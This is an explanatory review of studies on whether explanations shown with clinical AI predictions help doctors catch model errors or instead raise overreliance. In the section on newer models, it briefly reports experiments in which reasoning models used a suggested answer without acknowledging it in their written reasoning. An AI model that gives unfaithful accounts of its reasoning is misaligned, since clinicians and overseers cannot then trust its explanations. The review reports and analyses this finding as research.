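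The trial shows that a course of this kind does not prevent overreliance. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced overreliance. The trial also compared good advice with bad advice, not advice with and without reasons, so it can't show what effect the reasons had. If the errors came with convincing explanations, the explanations may have made them harder to spot, or physicians may have trusted the diagnosis whatever the explanation.

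### What newer models might change

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Spitzer and colleagues recruited radiologists in late 2025 but showed them output from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024. The physicians in Pakistan used GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. Chanda and colleagues' 2026 study used Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model they chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

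Newer models make fewer mistakes. Llama-4 Scout correctly answered about 86% of the questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew their sample. GPT-5, using the same retrieval system, correctly answered 93% of a very similar set, which would roughly halve the number of wrong answers. On questions based on recent case reports, which none of the models could have seen in training, the gap was wider, with GPT-5 at 80.5% and Llama 4 at 62.2%.

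Better answers would make persuasive citations more beneficial on average, even if doctors became no better at spotting errors. Suppose that apparent support really caused the differences that Chanda and colleagues found, and that the rates stayed the same with a better model. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the doctor wrong, counting only those in which one of them is right. For each such disagreement,

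net gain with apparent support = 0.769q − 0.652(1 − q)

net gain without it = 0.340q − 0.080(1 − q)

Apparent support improves accuracy when q is above about 57%. In the experiment, q was 78%, which gives net gains of 0.46 with apparent support and 0.25 without it. At 90%, the gains would be 0.63 and 0.30. Doctors would still abandon about two-thirds of their right answers when shown a wrong answer that seemed well supported, but they would see fewer such answers.

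However, the rates might change. A doctor who has rarely seen a model fail may check it less, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to recognize. Better retrieval could help if it stopped software from citing passages that merely match the topic.

Stronger models don't necessarily give more faithful reasons. In Matton and colleagues' tests, the two more advanced models scored no better than GPT-3.5. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem, because a model may use a hint without needing to mention it.

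Doctors may also see less of a model's reasoning than participants in these experiments did. Lack and colleagues point out that many products now hide the full reasoning and show only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". A summary is quicker to read, but it could leave out a step that a doctor would have recognized as wrong.

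## Studies of clinicians using or assessing tools for real care

Most experiments on explanations display them whether or not the participant wants them. At work, a doctor may have to click to see an explanation while other patients wait. Researchers can learn from usage logs, interviews and observation who opens explanations and when.

*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, a 2017 trial in general practice, logged how often doctors used software that offered advice on preventing strokes. Doctors clicked on 188 of 3,848 notifications (5%) to read the advice. The average doctor got fewer than one notification every two working days, so the software was hardly overloading them. The share of notifications that each doctor clicked ranged from none to nearly all, and use declined after the first month.

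Doctors may also ignore explanations that they have to click to open, although the click here opened the advice itself rather than a model's reasons. Suppose reading an explanation lowers overreliance by 20 percentage points, and doctors open it for a random 5% of patients. Overreliance across all patients then falls by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. An explanation that works well in an experiment could therefore make almost no difference in a clinic, unless doctors open it in the cases where they need it most.

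Logs alone can't show whether an explanation improved a decision. Doctors choose when to open explanations, and if they open them mainly for their hardest cases, they may make more mistakes in those cases than in others, even when the explanations help.

### Opening an explanation after a disagreement

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants thought aloud as they used a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. The mock-up showed three example patients and the features that contributed most to each patient's risk. It did not run a model, and the participants were not treating patients during the study.

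One clinician said they might open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the tool agreed with them. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but they quote only this clinician in support.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) heard similar comments when they interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They concluded that senior staff would look at explanations mainly when a prediction surprised them. These are opinions about what people would do, but dermatologists in the eye-tracking experiment on melanoma behaved similarly, looking more closely at an image when they disagreed with the model.

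This is a reasonable way to save effort. A disagreement means either the clinician or the model is wrong, so checking is more likely to catch a mistake.

### Errors that the clinician and the model share

If clinicians open explanations only when they disagree with the model, they won't check the cases where both have made the same mistake. In an invented example, a clinician answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and is right 80% of the time, while the model is right 85% of the time. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, the clinician also makes half of the model's errors.

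| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 725 |
| Only the clinician right | 120 | 75 |
| Only the model right | 170 | 125 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 75 |
| Explanations opened | 290 | 200 |

Even if the explanations settled every disagreement correctly, 30 errors would remain in the first case and 75 in the second. Overlapping errors seem likely in medicine. A misleading X-ray can lead both the doctor and the model to the wrong diagnosis, and a model trained on doctors' recorded diagnoses may repeat their mistakes.

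An explanation could help here by showing that the model's prediction matches the doctor's judgment for a bad reason. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia in an 85-year-old, and the model predicts pneumonia only because of the patient's age. The match should not make the doctor more confident, but the doctor can't know that without seeing the reason. Seeing the reason may not be enough, since the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model.

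Opening every explanation would also take time. If the clinician and the model make errors independently, they agree on 710 patients. Reading the explanations for those patients at ten seconds each would take about two hours and give the clinician a chance to catch 30 errors. Software could instead flag the cases in which the model relied on something unusual, as the red message in the apartment experiments did for odd layouts.

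Experiments can easily miss errors that a person and a model share. The two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed count only cases where the person and the model disagree, so they can't show whether explanations help people notice shared errors.

### Different reasons for the same prediction

Rahman and colleagues also asked participants about the problem that different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. The tool in their study warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition would trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, participants saw two lists of the three main factors behind the warning, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, the top factor on the first list was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the second list left it out. For the other, both lists included the vital sign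 that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

Two methods of explaining a prediction can disagree even when both describe the model correctly. Suppose a model predicts a 70% risk for anyone with low blood pressure, high lactate or both, and a 10% risk for everyone else. A patient has both. One method changes each finding to normal in turn and records how far the risk falls. Changing either one alone leaves the risk at 70%, so each finding gets a contribution of zero. SHAP averages each finding's effect over the orders in which the findings could be added. Whichever comes first raises the risk by 60 points and the other adds nothing, so each finding gets (60 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30 points. A doctor who saw only the first method's results might think that the model used neither finding.

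The conflicting lists did not worry most participants, as long as the prediction was right. They would examine the patient anyway and look for the cause themselves. One nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor. But some did react to the reasons. One doctor preferred the list that matched their own view of the patient, and another said that a factor out of context could make them less certain.

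Every prediction in these scenarios was correct, so the interviews don't show whether conflicting reasons would help clinicians recognize a false alarm. Clinicians using a real tool would usually see only one list of reasons, so the developer's choice of method could determine whether the reasons look odd. A clinician might then dismiss a warning that they would have acted on if they had seen the other list.

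Bad reasons for a prediction probably do less harm when the tool only flags a patient for a clinician to look at. One senior doctor in the Australian study would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found a similar limit at a Danish online clinic, where psychologists trusted the model only for low-risk uses such as screening patients before an interview.

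Six of the 14 Australian participants said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with distinguishing pneumonia from chronic lung disease. This supports the idea that clinicians want explanations more for hard tasks, but it does not show that explanations help with those tasks. Distinguishing two lung diseases is often difficult, and explanations did not help people with difficult decisions in the biography experiment.

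Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less once clinicians have learned from experience that a tool is reliable. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction, because the decision-support tools participants had used did not involve AI.

### What clinicians like and what they misread

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All of them saw the same prediction for the same patient, from a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that heart failure is about to get worse. It came with three explanations:

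- a bar chart of SHAP values, showing how much each blood value contributed
- a table of counterfactuals, showing how different blood values would change the predicted risk
- a rule, giving thresholds for two blood values that were enough for the model to call the risk high

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. Participants found the chart quick to read, and ten said that it agreed with their own clinical judgment. That agreement may be a poor reason to prefer the chart, because a chart that matches what a cardiologist already believes may increase their confidence without giving them a new way to check the prediction.

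Nine participants also commented positively on the information the chart gave them about the prediction's accuracy. A chart of contributions can help a cardiologist judge whether a prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the model is right.

The counterfactuals caused more serious misunderstandings. Six participants initially read the rows of the table as a series of measurements over time. Others saw that the table could suggest the wrong treatment. It showed a lower risk with higher hemoglobin, and one cardiologist warned that this might prompt an inappropriate blood transfusion. A counterfactual shows how the model's prediction would change if an input were different, but making that change in the patient may not help them.

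Clinicians in the HIV study were also tempted to treat the explanation as a guide to treatment. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would fix that before the other problems. Helping with transportation may well be a good idea, but a feature's share of the predicted risk doesn't show how much fixing that problem would lower the risk. An explanation can therefore lead to a bad decision even when the clinician rightly accepts a correct prediction.

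Another clinician in the same study could already judge a patient's risk from the viral load and wanted to know what to do about it. Current explanations mostly don't cover what to do, which may be one reason clinicians use them this way.

Haas and colleagues propose showing the bar chart by default and letting clinicians click for more detail. That would suit busy staff, but the study recorded only opinions about one case, not decisions. In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of an explanation did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

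### A working tool in nephrology and obstetrics

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed 16 clinicians using a working tool. Three hospital departments in China had already integrated the tool into their systems, but the study took place in a quiet office and used records of past patients. Thirteen clinicians from nephrology estimated dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year, and three from obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth in women expecting twins or more.

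Each participant assessed five patients with the tool and five with a plain summary of the records. The tool showed the predicted risk over time, the features that contributed to it, and a written summary from a language model.

| Measure | Participants | Without the tool | With the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
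| Time per patient | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

Participants felt more confident with the tool, but it is unclear whether they had good reason to. They got 29 of 40 decisions right with it and 25 of 40 without it. The plain summary also contained no prediction, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the prediction and everything shown with it.

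In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 times for the three junior ones. The senior clinicians also paged through the list of risk factors more often (2.0 times against 0.9). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as senior clinicians testing the model's logic while junior ones used the tool to organize their thinking. The recordings fit that interpretation, but they don't show why someone looked up a value. Several participants found the chart cluttered, so some of the extra activity may have been an effort to read it.

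The study included only three junior clinicians, so the difference may not apply more widely. If it does, designers face a problem, because the junior staff in this study explored explanations least, while some of the Australian participants expected junior staff to need them most.

The explanations did reveal some mistakes. A chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none, and said that doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. But a language model had written the summary and a separate model had calculated the risk, so an error in an explanation can make a doctor distrust a correct prediction.

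### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Researchers could measure what an explanation adds in real care by randomly assigning wards to get the same alert with or without reasons, but no study appears to have done this with a deployed tool. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, reports that 64 studies included explanations, but few showed how these would change what clinicians do or improve patients' outcomes.

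Trials that compare a whole system with ordinary care can show whether patients do better when staff use the tool as they normally would, which includes ignoring its explanations, but such trials don't isolate the effect of each part. In the large sepsis trial that Prescott and colleagues describe, for example, nobody can say how much of the fall in deaths came from the alerts rather than the staff education and feedback. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, another 2026 review, suggests that the benefit of the deployed TREWS alert may depend heavily on how promptly clinicians confirm and respond to it. Giving reasons for an alert could speed up confirmation by making the alert easier to check, or delay it by giving clinicians more to read, and a trial of the whole system can't separate these effects.

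Staff surveys suggest that many alerts have little effect on care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers assessed 362 alerts from a sepsis tool in use. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said that an alert had led to a change in the patient's care. Some may have already started treatment, in which case even a perfect explanation of the alert would not have changed their care decisions.

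The number of patients needed may also discourage researchers from testing explanations in hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average death rate in the two groups and d is the difference between them. Suppose an alert lowers deaths from 10% to 8.5%. A trial could detect this with about 6,000 patients per group. If adding reasons lowers deaths further, to 8.2%, a trial of the reasons would need about 136,000 per group, and more if it assigned whole wards.

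Studying clinicians' behavior would take far fewer patients. If showing reasons with alerts raised the share of false alerts that clinicians dismiss from 50% to 60%, the same formula gives a sample of about 400 false alerts per group. Researchers would also need to check that clinicians did not start dismissing more correct alerts.

### What regulators ask for

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) compares the revision with the 2022 version.

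For software to meet the condition that clinicians can review the basis of its advice, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing data, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Much of this information concerns the whole model, but most experiments with clinicians have tested explanations of individual predictions, so they leave much of what FDA recommends untested.

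FDA recognizes that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have little time. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review condition, however good its explanations are, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA therefore still regulates sepsis alarms and software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as medical devices.

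The EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which often include clinical ones. Haas and colleagues say these requirements are meant to ensure that users can interpret a system's output correctly and intervene when necessary.

Both sets of rules concern what clinicians are able to do. A developer can give clinicians everything they need to review a recommendation without showing that they will review it, or catch errors if they do. Evidence on their behavior suggests that clinicians are most likely to review a recommendation when they disagree with the model and have time, and least likely when they make the same mistake as the model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that they work.

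The requirements can still be useful. A clinician who doubts a recommendation can't check it if the software doesn't show its basis, and a hospital can use a description of the training data to reject an unsuitable tool before anyone relies on it. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the review condition. Developers could include wrong recommendations in those tests and compare how many errors clinicians catch when the basis is shown and when it isn't.

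Haas and colleagues point out that in Europe, a system generally needs certification as a medical device before clinicians can test it in live practice, but developers have to demonstrate its transparency to get that certification. Developers therefore have to design and defend their explanations before they can see how clinicians use them with patients.

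## What reviews of the studies find

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI-assisted decisions in medicine. They included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, because the results of a small experiment can depend on which clinicians happened to take part. The median study had 86 clinicians. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and only two took place in real clinical settings. In 12 studies, the researchers controlled the advice themselves instead of using a real model.

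Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, usually their accuracy. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explained advice than with advice alone.

Three studies found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging, because clinicians accepted it more often. Two of the three are also among the five that found an improvement. More persuasive explanations can have both effects if most of the advice in an experiment is right. One of the two appears to be the Johns Hopkins experiment on chest X-rays, which compared two kinds of explanation and had no prediction-only control.

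Explanations sometimes had the intended effect. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when its wrong advice came with an explanation, and in two others they accepted correct advice more often when it was explained.

### Experts and nonexperts

Researchers studied expertise more than any other factor. AI advice helped experts and nonexperts about equally in nine of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, helped nonexperts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Experts followed the AI's advice less often than nonexperts did in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship.

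Jackson and colleagues think this caution is roughly appropriate. An expert who rarely follows the AI will miss some good advice but also avoid some bad advice, which is a reasonable trade if the expert is already about as accurate as the model. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Most of these results concern AI advice as a whole, so they don't show whether explanations help experts less. The few studies of expertise and explanations together have conflicting results. In one, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, radiologists benefited from marked regions when the AI's confidence was low, while other physicians did not.

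### Why the review of medical imaging is more positive

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions about medical images. Of the 34 that measured effects on decisions, 23 (68%) reported a benefit, compared with five of 13 (38%) in the review by Jackson and colleagues. The table shows the results for four of the outcomes they examined.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
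|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Much of the difference between the two reviews may come from the studies' baselines. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons both with the same AI without explanations and with no AI at all. Their totals don't separate the two, so the 68% combines the benefit of explanations with the benefit of the predictions themselves.

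In the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was higher with a prediction and a heat map than without AI. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the heat map did not significantly improve accuracy further. When neurosurgeons changed their decisions because of the heat map, 31% of the changes were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues count the experiment as positive because of the overall gain, which can mislead readers about the heat map's effect.

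*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review with a similar problem. Most of its 140 studies compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone or made no such comparison. Explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty were used in 53 studies, and in 38 of those (72%) researchers reported that they improved interpretability and accuracy. That share is close to the figure for medical imaging, but it includes confidence scores as well as explanations. Strong and colleagues warn against treating their counts as estimates of how well AI works.

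The quality of the imaging studies is another reason for caution. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias. Three of those eight offer little evidence that explanations help. One is the experiment with neurosurgeons. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer images became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and heat maps during routine care but did not change their diagnoses.

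Ud Din and colleagues also excluded explanations that people had made by hand. This removed an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' overreliance on wrong advice.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and explanations based on medical concepts look more promising than heat maps. The two studies that found a safety benefit were both designed to make clinicians compare possibilities. In one, clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and in the other, they saw similar cases. This fits Fok and Weld's idea that people need to see the alternatives, but the studies included only 10 and 16 clinicians. The strongest evidence for examples comes from an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, where the main benefits were in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

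### Reviews of trust

Explanations raise clinicians' trust less reliably than the imaging review suggests. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies published by March 2023. In five, explanations increased trust. In three they had no clear effect, and in two they could raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation. Jackson and colleagues, whose search ran until May 2025, found that explanations improved attitudes such as trust in four studies, worsened them in three and had no effect in three.

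Some of the studies in the 2024 review barely test explanations. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is an association between two opinions, and physicians who already like AI may rate it highly on both. Another study measured radiologists' confidence in their own readings instead of their trust in the AI, and a third included only two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

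One of the more informative studies interviewed and surveyed 41 clinicians who made decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognize wrong ones. None of the ten studies assessed how much trust would have been appropriate.

### Pooled estimates from human-AI experiments

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of effects from many experiments, which gives more information than counting how many were positive. To compare results on different scales, researchers often use Hedges' g, which is approximately

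g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means an improvement of about five points.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) is the pooled analysis that comes closest to testing whether explanations help. It found no effect of explanations on performance when the comparison group saw only the AI's predictions.

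*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. The table gives g, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

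| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with person alone | Person with AI, compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, all | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 2024, AI with explanations | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| 2024, AI without explanations | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| 2026, all | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

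People usually do better with AI help than without it, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 data, explanations made almost no difference to either result. If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference between effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.65 would be 0.3 percentage points.

This doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval for their difference is roughly −0.20 to 0.14, so explanations might still add more than a percentage point of accuracy. The comparison is also between different experiments, and researchers may have tested explanations with weaker models or on different tasks, which could hide a benefit or create a false one.

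The 2026 analysis found the opposite. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This might mean that written reasons from language models work better than older explanations, but the analysis has the same weakness. Gains were also larger when the AI was better than people, which happened mostly in decision-making tasks. If explanations were more common in those tasks, they would appear to help even if they did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and they did not adjust for the number of factors they tested.

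Neither of these meta-analyses is restricted to clinicians. Some newer analyses are, including one of 52 clinical studies that Strong and colleagues describe and a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, but they cover collaboration with AI as a whole. No published meta-analysis appears to pool results on how adding an explanation to the same advice affects clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues considered the imaging studies too different to pool.

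### The limits of counting studies

A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. In the eye-tracking experiment on melanoma, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which is 0.29 standard deviations of the changes in individual dermatologists' accuracy. If that is the true benefit, an experiment with the same design and 76 dermatologists would have about a 70% chance of finding a significant improvement. The chance would be about 34% with 30 clinicians, the minimum in the review by Jackson and colleagues, and about 13% with ten, the median in the imaging review.

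Small studies also overestimate the effects they do find. With ten clinicians, the average gain would have to be at least 0.72 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points, to be statistically significant. That is two and a half times the true benefit. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, published small studies will make explanations look much better than they are. In both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments showed larger gains from AI over people working alone.

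If explanations always improved accuracy by 0.29 standard deviations and every study had 30 clinicians, about four of the 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues counted would find a significant improvement and the other nine would not. The six studies that found no effect are therefore weak evidence that explanations don't work. Small samples are a less likely explanation for the two studies that found harm, because a study of 30 clinicians would almost never find significant harm if the true effect were a benefit. The effect of explanations probably differs between studies, and some explanations may do harm.

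Counting successes also groups very different explanations together. Jackson and colleagues included anything that researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions. Ud Din and colleagues list 33 methods, although 37 of the 51 studies they reviewed used heat maps or similar displays of what influenced the model. Five successes out of 13 is weak evidence of whether a particular explanation, such as a box around a fracture, will help with a particular task.

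The scarcity of wrong advice in these studies is a more serious problem, because explanations are supposed to help clinicians reject it. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. In one of the six, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions even though some cases were deliberately misclassified. When an experiment includes little wrong advice, its accuracy result mostly shows whether explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice.

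### Whether any review tests task difficulty

Jackson, Ud Din and Rosenbacke each published a review with colleagues, but none of the three teams tested whether explanations help more when the task is harder. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not include task difficulty among the factors in either of their meta-analyses.

The factor in the 2024 meta-analysis closest to task difficulty is whether people or the AI did better alone, since tasks on which AI beats people are often ones that people find hard. AI improved people's performance by 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better alone and by 0.40 when people were. These figures measure the benefit of AI advice as a whole, and a good prediction has more room to help when people do badly without it, so the difference is not clear support for the argument.

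Some of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed also suggest that people may use advice more when a task is hard for them. In two studies, clinicians who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. In another, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but they made up for the loss by relying on the AI. These results don't show whether an explanation helps people use the advice well.

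A proper test would compare the benefit of explanations on hard and easy cases:

effect of difficulty = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy with predictions alone, on hard cases) − (the same difference on easy cases)

Testing whether the benefit of transparency depends on a case's difficulty takes much more data than measuring the average benefit. If half the cases are hard, the separate estimates for hard and easy cases each use half the data and have twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. An experiment would therefore need about four times as many observations to detect a difference in benefit between hard and easy cases that is as large as the average benefit. Most experiments with clinicians are too small to measure even the average benefit reliably.

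In 29 of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians worked with images or video. Jackson and colleagues note that interpreting images may depend more on searching, whereas other diagnoses depend more on weighing hypotheses. Explanations that help clinicians find something in an image could therefore raise the average benefit in these reviews without helping them choose between plausible diagnoses or treatments.
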